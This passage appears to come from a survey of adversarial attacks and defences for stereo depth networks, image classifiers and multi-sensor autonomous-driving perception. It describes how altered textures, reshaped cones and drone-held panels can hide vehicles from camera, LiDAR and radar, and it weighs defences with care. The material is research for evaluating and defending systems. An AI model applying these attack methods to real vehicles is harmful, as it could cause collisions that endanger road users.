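The attacks so far could give one physical point a lighter shade in the left image and a darker one in the right. Paint or a sticker cannot normally do that, because both cameras record the same surface. In 2022 Cheng, Wu and Healey, in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, removed this freedom from the attacker. They used the true disparity to find corresponding pixels and made the same change to both:

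left image: *I*ᴸ(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*x* − *D*, *y*)

right image: *I*ᴿ(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P* is the attacker's pattern and *D* is the true disparity at that point of the left image. If two corresponding pixels have brightness 120 and 122, the attack might change them to 127 and 129, but the difference stays at 2. A program that only compared brightness would rate the correct match as highly as before. The pattern also provides a clue to the correct match, since it changes both views of each point by the same amount.

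The networks failed anyway. With changes of up to 3% of the brightness range, the share of pixels off by more than 3 rose from 0.16% to 54.80% for PSMNet. For two newer networks, GANet and LEAStereo, it rose from 0.10% to 29.94% and from 0.42% to 29.09%. Without the constraint, the same limit gave 89.91%, 79.11% and 64.31%. Consistency therefore made the attack weaker, but far from harmless. Cheng and colleagues traced the problem to the learned features, which the attack can make dissimilar even when the underlying pixels still agree. (Their test images included some on which the networks had trained, which makes the error rates on unaltered images look unusually good.)

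They also placed digital patches of 40 by 40 pixels on fairly flat surfaces in ten scenes, leaving the true depth unchanged, to imitate something an attacker could put up in a street. For GANet, the share of wrong pixels over the whole image rose from 0.12% to 9.09%.

### Matching by rank instead of learned features

Cheng and colleagues responded by replacing the learned features in the matching step with the census transform, an older hand-designed method. It compares each pixel with its neighbours and records 1 for a neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for one that is darker. The matching cost of two patches is the number of positions at which these bits differ. A neural network still smooths the costs and fills in difficult areas, using features from the left image alone.

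The bits are hard to change. If an attacker can alter each pixel by at most ε, a comparison can flip only when the two pixels differ by no more than 2ε. For example, a central pixel might have brightness 64 and eight neighbours of 124, 74, 32, 124, 18, 157, 116 and 84. A 3% limit is about 7.7 levels on a scale of 255, so the attacker could flip only the comparison with the 74, the one neighbour within 15.3 levels of the centre.

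A test of this defence has to account for gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction an attack should follow, so weak attacks fail and the defence looks stronger than it is. A yes-or-no comparison has no useful gradient, so without special treatment a gradient attack cannot get through the matching step. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the comparison with a steep but smooth curve when computing attacks, which makes their test adaptive.

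The network with census matching had 3.75% wrong pixels under the consistent 3% attack and 11.29% under the unconstrained one. Its error on unaltered images was 0.27%. On KITTI's public ranking it was somewhat less accurate than the best networks, with 2.39% wrong pixels against 1.65% for LEAStereo.

These robustness figures may still be too favourable. The curve multiplies brightness differences by about 100,000 before applying a standard S-shaped function. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, even a difference of one level falls on the flat part of the function, where the gradient is practically zero. The attack then gets useful gradients only from pixels of almost equal brightness. An attack with a gentler curve, or one that needs no gradients, might have done more damage.

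Training on attacked images narrowed the gap between designs. Under the consistent 3% attack, the trained PSMNet had 1.40% wrong pixels, about the same as the 1.39% for census matching with the same training. But PSMNet's error on unaltered images rose from 0.16% to 0.66%. Wong and colleagues had found that this kind of training did not reduce stereo networks' accuracy, so the loss seems to depend on how the training is done. The benefit also carried over less well to other scenes. On an earlier KITTI collection, under a 6% attack, the trained PSMNet had 12.28% wrong pixels and the trained census network had 5.95%.

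### A car that blends into its background

By the early 2020s, researchers had printed or simulated many patches that fooled depth estimation from a single camera. A single-camera system judges distance from appearance, so a patch that changes an object's appearance can directly change the estimated distance. A stereo system also measures where the patch is, using its disparity, the shift in its position between the two views. A patch on a car's rear door has the same disparity as the door, so the correct match between the views is still available.

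Some researchers had also designed patches for stereo by pasting a pattern into both images with a sideways shift between them. When a patch is on a real car, the two cameras see the curved surface from slightly different positions, so the two views differ by more than a shift. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, placed two of these patches on a three-dimensional car in a driving simulator and found that the patches lost most of their effect. Flat patches also cover only part of the car and work only from a narrow range of angles.

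Their own attack covers the whole car with a printed texture. To design it, they take a stereo pair of a real street and replace a vehicle in it with a computer model that has the texture applied, drawn separately from each camera's true position. The stereo network estimates the depth, and the program adjusts the texture to bring the car's estimated depth closer to that of the surrounding background. It treats the upper and lower parts of the car separately, because the road beside the wheels is much nearer than whatever lies behind the roof. Other terms in the calculation favour smooth patterns and printable colours. Randomly changing the lighting and adding noise during design helps the texture work in varied conditions.

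The attack depended on drawing the two views correctly. When the designers used the left camera's viewpoint for both images, the finished texture altered the estimated depth of only 1.9% of the car's pixels, compared with 57.3% when they used the correct viewpoints.

In the simulator CARLA, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a car still stood out in depth from its surroundings. With the stereo network PSMNet, 63.1% of a plain car's pixels stood out, compared with 47.5% and 51.0% for cars with the two earlier patches and 5.8% for a car with the full texture. Four other networks gave similar results. The team then connected the stereo networks to Apollo, an open-source driving system. The simulated vehicle hit the textured car in 62% to 76% of runs, depending on the network, compared with 4% to 17% for the patches and none for a plain or randomly coloured car. They report that the system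 combined finished detections before planning but do not name the sensors, so the collision rates are weak evidence of how a vehicle with a working LiDAR would perform.

Although the paper's title says "full-scale", the real-world test used a model car printed at one-thirtieth of full size. The team photographed it with two iPhones, collecting 300 stereo pairs. Between 6.7% and 9.5% of the textured car's pixels stood out from the background, compared with 40% to 56% for the plain model. This shows that the texture still works when printed and photographed with real lenses in real light. The team did not test it by driving towards a full-size car covered in the texture.

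The attacker needs a stereo network to design against, but it doesn't have to be the one in the target vehicle. A texture made for PSMNet also worked on GA-Net, where 8.7% of pixels were outliers, and on RAFT-Stereo, where 12.8% were. Once printed, the texture doesn't need to be adjusted to suit the scene.

Zhao and colleagues attacked five standard networks, none of which used census matching. A painted attack would pose a different problem for that defence, because paint can change brightness by more than 3% and lets the attacker set the result of any comparison. The correct match would still agree well, since both cameras see the same paint, but a repeating texture could make wrong matches agree just as well, as wallpaper does for human viewers. Whether such a texture would fool the rest of the network is an open question.

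### Training the two branches to stay smooth

Other defences keep the basic matching method. *Counteracting Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) adds two penalties during training. One grows if an attack changes the distance between the network's left and right image features, and the other grows if the attack changes the merged features.

The network could reduce a crude version of the first penalty to zero by producing identical features for both images, but those features would contain no information about depth. The method avoids this by limiting how sharply each branch responds to small changes in its own image. An improved version also replaces the network's activation functions, which switch abruptly from zero to a rising line, with smooth curves.

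AANet's average error was 11.17 on unaltered images and 88.55 under the strongest attack. After training with strong attacks, most errors in a set of tests with a one-step attack were below 15, while training with weak attacks usually left them above 20. The defence added almost no delay in use, since it changes the training but not the network's structure.

These results are hard to compare with the others. AANet's average error of 11.17 on unaltered images is poor if the unit is pixels, since in *Stereopagnosia* only 1.33% of its pixels were off by more than 3. More importantly, Sun and colleagues do not report recomputing their attacks against the finished network. In Berger's experiments, patterns recomputed this way defeated retrained networks, so Sun's figures are evidence of robustness only to attacks computed without accounting for the defence.

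### Averaging over shifted copies

A more recent method requires no training at all. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by a few whole pixels, compute its features, shift the features back by the same amount, and repeat this for many different shifts. The network then continues with the average:

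φ̂(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ⁻¹ φ(*g*ᵢ *x*)

where *g*ᵢ is one of the *N* shifts, *g*ᵢ⁻¹ undoes it, and φ computes the features. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give 25 copies. The idea is that the contents of an ordinary picture survive a small shift, while an attack depends on how its pattern lines up with the grid on which the network computes its features. Undoing each shift is particularly important for stereo, where a leftover shift would count as a change in distance.

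Lao and colleagues tested the method on PSMNet with KITTI images. The table shows the results for a repeated gradient attack, with shifts of up to two pixels.

| Limit on change | Average error, undefended | Average error, defended | Wrong pixels, undefended | Wrong pixels, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6.8 pixels | 3.8 pixels | 39% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 64.0 pixels | 18.0 pixels | 85% | 71% |
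| 1% | 131.7 pixels | 44.8 pixels | 99% | 89% |
| 2% | 161.7 pixels | 77.6 pixels | 100% | 96% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in error of up to 71.9%, is the fall from 64 to 18 pixels in the second row. The figure is correct, but most pixels there remain wrong, and an error of 18 pixels would move the example car from 10 metres to 20.6. The method mainly reduces the largest errors, and the resulting depth map would still be unsafe to drive by. Simply blurring the features did almost nothing, so undoing the shifts does make a difference.

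The stereo attacks were not designed to account for the averaging. Lao and colleagues ran an adaptive test, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, rather than on stereo images. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. A network already trained on attacked images scored 46.37% against a 100-step attack, and adding the defence raised this to 55.17%. When the attacker could compute gradients through every shifted copy, the figure fell to 52.39%, and creating the attack took eight times as long.

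In image classification, the defence therefore kept about two thirds of its gain against a fully informed attacker. There is no comparable figure for stereo, where the defended network already got most pixels wrong against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

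## Many versions of one image: the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

The shifted copies that Lao and colleagues averaged all came from one picture. If such copies protected a classifier as well as extra cameras would, nobody would need to buy and calibrate them. Human vision seems to offer a precedent. The eye moves constantly and resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the brain receives a stream of slightly different images of the same object. Researchers have been trying to build something similar into image classifiers since at least 2015.

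### Moving the gaze

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, computed attacks on whole photographs and then gave the network only a cropped part, resized to fit its input. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. The classifier AlexNet scored 78.4% on unaltered photographs and 0.5% on attacked ones. Cropping the attacked photographs to the object raised the score to 78.0%. Those crops used hand-drawn boxes around the objects, but crops chosen by a program that predicts where people look still gave 70.8%.

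Luo and colleagues' explanation resembles the idea behind Lao's shifted copies. Training exposes a network to objects at many positions and sizes, so cropping an image hardly affects the network's response to the object but disrupts the attack pattern.

Their test favoured the defence, though, because the attack targeted the whole picture rather than the crop and made a change just large enough to fool the network. The team also computed attacks against a crop. These worked, but moving the crop slightly restored most of the accuracy, so the team concluded that a defender could always switch to a different crop. An attacker could respond with a change designed to work on many crops at once, but the team did not try this.

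Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, made this criticism and ran a harder test. Their classifier chooses a series of 77-by-77-pixel patches from a 224-by-224-pixel picture and averages its answers over them. A gradient attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.8% of its range reduced the classifier's accuracy on 3,906 ImageNet photographs from 70.1% to 0.2%. It also reduced the accuracy of an older gaze-based classifier from 66.6% to 0.9%.

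Choosing a patch is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so a gradient attack might have made the classifier look less or more vulnerable than it was. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added an attack that needs only the network's outputs and tries up to 819,200 altered inputs for each photograph. It cut their classifier's accuracy to 0.3% and the older classifier's to 5.2%. All four models in the comparison, two of which had no gaze mechanism, fell below 1% accuracy under at least one of the attacks.

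Imitating the retina worked slightly better. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, resampled each picture densely around a chosen point and more sparsely farther out, repeated this for five points and averaged the network's scores. The attack could compute gradients through the whole process. For changes of up to 2%, this method and a related one using crops of several sizes improved accuracy by 0 to about 30%, depending on the attack and the pictures. Both methods made little difference against larger changes, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to zero once changes reached 5%.

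The benefit seems to have come from the uneven sampling. When Reddy and colleagues shrank and re-enlarged the pictures evenly instead, the network did worse under attack than their best ordinary network.

### One picture at four resolutions

Despite this record, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that using copies of one image could make a classifier about as hard to fool as the best defences then known. The tests used 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories.

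"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" makes four versions of the picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds random noise to each, enlarges them all to the same size and adds noise again. It also shifts each version at random by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The shifts imitate microsaccades, the tiny involuntary movements of the eye. The four versions then enter the network together, stacked as one input with 12 colour channels instead of three, so each prediction takes only one run of the network.

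Fort and Lakshminarayanan built the classifier by replacing the first and last layers of an existing network, ResNet152, and training it briefly with very small adjustments. Larger adjustments could produce networks that were just as accurate on ordinary pictures but much easier to fool.

Shrinking a picture removes some attacks. If the program shrinks by averaging, each pixel of the smallest version is the mean of a block of 64 original pixels. Changes of random sign within the block mostly cancel, typically shifting the mean by an eighth of their size. But if an attacker raises all 64 pixels by the same amount, the mean rises by that amount too. An attack therefore needs broad patches of light and dark as well as fine detail to affect all four versions.

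### Predictions from inside the network

ResNet152 processes a picture in a long series of layers, and normally only the last one gives the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small extra classifier on the output of each intermediate layer. When they attacked the final answer, for instance to change "dog" to "car", the classifiers on most earlier layers still answered "dog". Attacks on an early or middle layer also mostly had little effect on classifiers in the other parts of the network.

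"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" concludes that the network's layers make partly independent mistakes, and combines their predictions into what it calls a self-ensemble. The evidence for this independence is weaker than it looks, because each of the attacks behind this conclusion targeted a single layer. Even if a change designed to fool layer 50 leaves layer 10 unaffected, a different change may fool both.

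### CrossMax, worked by hand

One extreme score can dominate an average of predictions, just as one false distance reading can. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid does not set the price. The rule has three steps:

1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all its scores, so that its preferred class gets 0.
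2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
3. Take the median of the remaining scores for each class, and choose the class with the highest median.

Suppose three predictors each score a picture of a dog for the classes dog, car and cat, in that order, and an attacker has fooled the third predictor.

| Predictor | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
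|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
| Second | 3, 1, 1 | 0, −2, −2 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Third (fooled) | 0, 20, 0 | −20, 0, −20 | −20, 0, −18 |

The mean of the original scores is 2 for dog, 7.3 for car and 0.3 for cat, so averaging picks car. The medians after step 2 are 0, −2 and −1, so CrossMax picks dog.

A plain median of the original scores would also have picked dog here, but the two subtractions made a large difference on real networks. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten networks and limited changes to 1.6%, accuracy under attack was 4% without the subtractions, 22% with them, and 0% when they were done in reverse order.

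The second subtraction discards how high a class's scores are and keeps only how much they vary, which has an odd side effect. If the second predictor had given cat a 0 instead of a 1, cat would have tied with dog, even though both unfooled predictors rated cat lowest.

For a self-ensemble, the rule uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the median, because early layers are usually less accurate than late ones.

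### The reported robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, using its version for randomised defences. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 3.1% of the range.

| Version of the defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 41% | 25% |
| With the layers combined by CrossMax | 53% | 46% |
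| Three such self-ensembles combined | 72% | 48% |
| Best earlier defence | 74% | 43% |

The headline figures of 72% and 48% come from a version with three self-ensembles, each from a separate training run. On unaltered pictures, this version scored 90% and 68%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 pictures, so the 72% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Even so, the result was striking because, unlike the best earlier defences, this one had not been trained on attacked images. Such training is slow and tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. Adding a little of it raised the defence's scores to 78% and 51%.

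The pictures the attacks produced seemed to support the numbers. When a plain grey image is changed to raise an ordinary network's score for a category, the result looks like noise, but with this network it was a recognisable picture of the category. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a photograph of a pear to make the network answer "apple", the changes added an edge that divided the pear into two apples. Earlier researchers had seen similar behaviour in networks that really were hard to fool. The pictures also suggested that gradients could guide an attack on this defence, at least when the attack could make large changes.

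### How the defence hid its weakness

Much of this apparent robustness came from gradient masking, which hides the direction an attack should follow. The yes-or-no comparisons in census matching can hide it too.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) traced the masking to two parts of the design, one of which was its randomness. Each run uses new noise and new shifts, so the same picture produces a different error and a different gradient every time. When the team plotted the error for a grid of pictures around a starting point, the surface was full of spikes. Using the same random choices for every run made it much smoother, and averaging over many runs revealed a broad slope that an attack could follow.

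The other part was CrossMax. For each class, the rule returns one layer's score after two subtractions, so the gradient reflects only the few layers that supply those values. A small change to the image can change which layers those are, and the old gradient then points the wrong way. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered this switching a strength because it keeps changing the attacker's target. Switching makes it harder to use gradients to find an image that fools the model, but such an image still exists.

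Ensemble Everything Everywhere had included its own checks for gradient masking. In one test, replacing the final selection step of CrossMax with a mean reduced robust accuracy from 58% to 39%. The paper argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But the test kept both subtraction steps, and the attack still had to deal with the random noise.

A more direct check is to test the attack on a network whose weakness is known in advance. Zhang and colleagues replaced the defended network's last layer with one trained so that every test picture was guaranteed to have a wrongly classified neighbour within the permitted limit. An adequate attack should find that neighbour every time. The attack from the original evaluation found it in only 60% of cases, so its failure on a picture in that evaluation did not show that the picture was robust.

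### The stronger attack

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the defence from its published code. The larger networks behind the 72% were not public. Under AutoAttack, the retrained networks had robust accuracies of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The table shows how these accuracies changed as they improved the attack, with the limit still at 3.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
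| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more averaging, more steps and another error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

To attack the defence, an attacker can build a substitute network that averages the layers' scores instead of combining them with CrossMax. The substitute has usable gradients, so the attacker can use it to find pictures that fool it, then test those pictures on the real defence. Pictures that fool most of the substitute's layers usually fool CrossMax too.

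Averaging gradients deals with the randomness. Instead of attacking one random version of the input, the attacker looks for a change δ, within the limit, that maximises

average over *t* of *J*(*f*(*t*(*x* + δ)), *y*)

where *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *t* a random choice of noise and shifts, *f* the network and *J* its error. In practice the attack estimates the gradient of this average from up to 100 random choices at each step. Researchers call the technique expectation over transformation, and it had been in use for years. Every other part of the attack was an existing technique as well.

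On CIFAR-10, the final 10.9% is about what guessing among ten categories would score. Guessing on CIFAR-100 would score 1%, so the defence keeps some robustness there, but far less than the 43% of the best earlier defence. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 pictures from each collection and repeated each measurement ten times. The final figures had a spread of one to two and a half points, so chance can't explain the gap. They did not test the versions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also trained on attacked images, and the 78% and 51% reported for those versions come only from the original evaluation.

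Recognisable attack images turned out to be poor evidence that the defence was robust. Only some of the images that fooled it contained changes a person could interpret, such as a cat that looked more like a dog. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable attack images but had low robustness.

### A bug in the attack, and a reply

The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported that almost no robustness remained. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the error to how the attack applied its 3.1% limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change therefore grew from 8 levels after the first round to nearly 16 after the second and about 24 after the third. After 20 rounds it could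 reach 160 levels, or 63% of the range. In one example from the attack's code, the change was 83 levels, which anyone could see.

Fort found the bug in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the result. The attack's designers acknowledged it and thanked him in the corrected paper, which contains the figures in the table above. That paper also adds results from a second team that had examined the defence independently. In the new version of their own attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished pictures to disk and used a separate program to test them on the original defence. A faulty attack can make a defence look weaker than it is, so researchers have to check attacks as carefully as defences.

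Fort makes two arguments for the defence in his note. First, in a preliminary measurement, he found more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger self-ensemble that used all 54 layers and an attack that respected the limit. This is better than the retrained network's 13.6%, but it is less than half of the 48% first reported, unless the true figure is well above 20%.

Fort's second argument is that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of categories. Most people agreed with the network that a picture of a house was a road and a picture of the sea was a mountain. If people make the same mistake, it is hard to call it a failure of the network.

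The point is fair for pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, where a change of 3.1% can matter to people too. But two examples and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. The best earlier defence also kept 43% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the same limit. If that figure is sound, attackers can't truly change the content of the pictures it still classified correctly, so ambiguous pictures can't explain the whole fall to 14%, or even to 20%.

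The note did not include a repaired defence, and none seems to have followed.

### Copies of an attacked picture

The random shifts and lower resolutions change how the network receives an attack, but every version comes from the same altered pixels. An attacker would have to succeed several times to win a vote among independent sensors, but can design a single change that works on all the copies together by maximising the average error across them. The layers of a network have the same problem, because each receives its input from the layers before it and so all of them depend on the same picture.

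Elsewhere in their paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed how well a single change can work across resolutions. They built attacks by adding together patterns at different resolutions, from a single pixel enlarged to cover the whole picture up to full detail. One attack, which they computed on open models in about a minute, changed a photograph of a sea turtle by up to 12% to make it resemble a cannon. GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus all described the result as a cannon, but Gemini Advanced still described a turtle.

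Copies can still be worth a little, as the modest gain that Lao and colleagues kept against an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 suggests.

Using several different networks on the same picture does not remove the common cause of failure either. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of language models that receive a picture through several vision encoders at once. In every combination, the weakest encoder set the limit on robustness, even under stronger attacks. A group of encoders with independent failures and a sound voting rule should have done better than its weakest member.

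Some recent work on ensembles makes narrower claims. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a defence called SAFER, which held up against AutoAttack images computed on a different model. The paper also tests an attacker who targets SAFER directly, but it claims robustness only to attacks transferred from other models. It describes a fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge for defences based on random alterations.

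## One object that hides from camera, LiDAR and radar

Every copy of an altered picture contains the alteration, but a LiDAR or radar measures the scene directly with its own signal. An attacker could still use a separate tool against each sensor, such as a sticker for the camera and a laser for the LiDAR. Cao and colleagues rejected that approach because it costs more, is easier to notice and needs precise coordination. They looked for a single change to the scene that would affect both camera and LiDAR, and chose the shape of an object.

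Reshaping part of an object's surface changes where laser pulses bounce off it, which moves points in the LiDAR's point cloud. It also changes the object's outline and shading in the camera's picture. A reshaped traffic cone therefore affects both sensors for as long as it stands on the road, and the attack needs no electronics or timing. Cao and colleagues left the cone's colour alone because odd colours would attract attention, and they found that changing the shape was enough.

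### Designing a shape with simulated sensors

The design starts from a computer model of an ordinary object, whose surface is a mesh of small flat faces. A program places the model in a recorded street scene and simulates what each sensor would record from its own position on the car. It then runs the car's detection networks on both simulated recordings, works out which way to move each corner of the mesh to make the networks less confident, moves the corners slightly and repeats. In simplified form, it looks for the shape *S*′ that minimises

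average over *t* of [*C*ᶜ(*t*(*S*′)) + *C*ᴸ(*t*(*S*′))] + λ · *R*(*S*′, *S*)

Here *S* is the original shape, and *t* places the object at a random position and angle. *C*ᶜ and *C*ᴸ are the camera and LiDAR networks' confidence that an object is there. *R* mainly penalizes rough surfaces, and λ sets its weight. In the main tests, each corner could move at most 2 cm along each axis, or about 3.5 cm in a straight line. A later attack also averaged over random changes like *t* to defeat the random shifts in Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

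The attack lowers both networks' confidence because of how the target systems combine their sensors. Baidu Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, use late fusion, which merges the two networks' lists of objects by fixed rules. If the cone is on neither list, no merging rule can restore it, so the attacker doesn't need to know the rule. A consistency check between the lists would find no conflict, because both show an empty road.

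The LiDAR software divides space into cells and computes figures such as the number of points in each. This step has no useful gradient because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a steep, smooth curve, much as Cheng and colleagues did to attack their own census matching. The resulting gradient method hid a cone in 100% of scenes, compared with 9% for a search without gradients that ran longer on similar computing resources.

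### From recorded scenes to a simulated crash

The team paired each of two LiDAR networks with each of two camera networks, giving four target systems. The objects were a traffic cone one metre high, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. They tested each object in 100 KITTI scenes in which the system always detected the normal version. The object stood 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h, and an attack counted as successful only if both networks missed it.

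The cone and the bench went undetected in all 100 scenes, and the toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the system. Random dents of about the same average size as the computed ones hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the networks usually detected a cone with ordinary damage. Even when corners could move only half a centimetre along each axis, the attack succeeded 76% of the time. In a survey of 105 drivers, about 60% accepted the reshaped cone as a real traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the normal one.

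Objects designed for one of the four systems fooled the others about 75% of the time. This figure probably overstates how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar car. Each system shares a network with two of the other three, so in most of these tests the attacker had designed the object to fool half of the target system.

The physical tests were more limited. Early in the project, before losing access to a car with a LiDAR, the team drove it around a printed cube with 75 cm sides. An older Apollo network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. Cao and colleagues say on their website that the camera also missed the cube in their videos, but the paper gives measurements only for the LiDAR.

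To test both sensors, they printed a cone at about one-seventh of full size and placed it on a paper road in front of a real LiDAR and a phone camera. With the newest Apollo networks, the sensors detected a normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both missed the reshaped one at 18. With an older LiDAR network, which the team had not designed the shape to fool, both sensors missed the reshaped cone at 17 positions but also missed the normal one at 4. All 20 positions lay within a 6 cm square, equivalent to a 40 cm square on a real road, so the test covered little more than one viewpoint.

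Finally, the team connected Apollo to a driving simulator. At 30 km/h, the simulated car hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs and stopped in front of the normal cone in all 100. The runs used the same cone on the same single-lane road and differed only slightly, so they show that the failure was repeatable but not how often it would happen on other roads.

The team never put a full-size cone in front of a moving car with both sensors running. The attack also assumes full knowledge of the target's networks, and the tests covered only open-source software of the time. The team informed 31 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. About 60% replied, and most of those were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

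The best of four defensive filters replaced each pixel or laser point with the median of its neighbours, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without harming detection of normal objects. Retraining one camera network on attacked images reduced the success rate to 69%. The filters were tested only against attacks designed without them in mind, and Cao and colleagues point out that attacks adapted to filters of this kind are known to get past them.

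### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues thought that radar might make their attack harder but doubted that it would stop it, because an object's shape also affects radar echoes. Researchers at the University at Buffalo later found some support for this doubt, with results suggesting that printed objects placed on a vehicle could hide it from radar systems that use AI (Kaiser, 2024).

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked all three sensors together. They first tested an earlier printed object that another team had designed to hide a car from camera and LiDAR when placed on its roof. In 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar data, the camera network detected the car 1% of the time and the LiDAR network 51%. The radar, which the object wasn't designed to fool, detected the car every time, so the attack never succeeded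 in these scenes against a system that accepts a detection from any sensor.

Their own attack uses small flat panels near the car or attached to it. Each panel has a coloured pattern designed to mislead the camera network. The panel also reflects laser pulses, which adds some points to the LiDAR point cloud and blocks others. Its smooth metal layer reflects radio waves like a mirror, so at the right angle it sends them away from the radar instead of back to it.

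The panels can hide a car from radar by covering only the parts that reflect most strongly. A radar reports an object only if its echo is stronger than a threshold, which the software sets from the level of background noise. Covering those parts can bring the car's total echo below that threshold. Lowering the threshold to detect the car would also make the radar report trees, buildings and lamp posts, causing false alarms and needless braking.

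Zhu and colleagues tested the attack with a Lincoln MKZ that carried all three sensors. At two locations, they drove it towards a black saloon car, closing the distance from 30 metres to 5. Two drones each held a panel, and the panels had a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre. In another test, the team disguised the panels as an advertisement and a roof sign on the target car. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the target car.

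| Test | Frames | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drone attack | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Panels held by drones | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| Before the sign attack | 161 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Panels disguised as signs | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% |

In the drone test, at least one sensor detected the car in 10% of frames. The attack therefore succeeded 90% of the time even when a detection by any one sensor counted, which is the rule most favourable to detection and is like the cautious braking rule for two sensors. No sensor detected the car from farther than 15 metres, and within the last 10 metres at least one detected it in 24% of frames. When the team passed the detections to Apollo's planning software, the planned drive ended in a collision in both places.

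Multiplying sensors' error rates can give a very misleading estimate of how often they fail together. Before the drone attack, the LiDAR missed the car in 3% of frames, the camera in 1%, and the radar in none. If the LiDAR and camera misses were independent, both would miss it in about 3 frames out of 10,000. With the panels in place, all three sensors missed it at the same time in 90% of frames.

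The experiment assumes an attacker who knows the whole perception system and chooses the place, but who doesn't need the target car's own recordings and can design the panels with data from similar sensors or a simulator. The team tested only speeds of 8 to 32 km/h. The camera and LiDAR networks were YOLOv3 and PointPillars, designs from 2018 and 2019 that Apollo and Autoware used, so the detection rates may not carry over to newer networks. Zhu and colleagues later presented the attack again in a poster at NDSS, a computer security conference, without new measurements.

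Zhu and colleagues also tried one defence, which retrains the system to depend less on the positions around a car where a panel would do the most damage. This reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to about 50% on KITTI scenes. They do not report whether they redesigned the panels against the retrained system, so an adaptive attack might do better.

### A shared cause despite different physics

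Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes several parts fail together. The reshaped cone is a simple example, because its shape alone misleads both sensors. The panels affect each sensor differently, so the common cause is harder to see. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each property of the panels could change the sensors' confidence that a car was there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The angle had a large effect on radar (0.65) but little on LiDAR (0.15) or the camera (0.12), and colour affects only the camera. Position had a large effect on all three sensors (0.81 for LiDAR, 0.94 for the camera and 0.93 for radar).

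The sensors sit on the same car and look at the same object from nearly the same direction, so something in the right place can interfere with light, laser pulses and radio waves together. When the team placed the panels at random but still optimised their other properties, the attack's success rate on KITTI scenes fell from 94% to 1%.

Using different kinds of software for the sensors did not help either. The camera and LiDAR relied on neural networks, whose weaknesses are well known, while the radar used ordinary signal processing and a threshold. Yet the radar was the only sensor that never detected the car during the attack.

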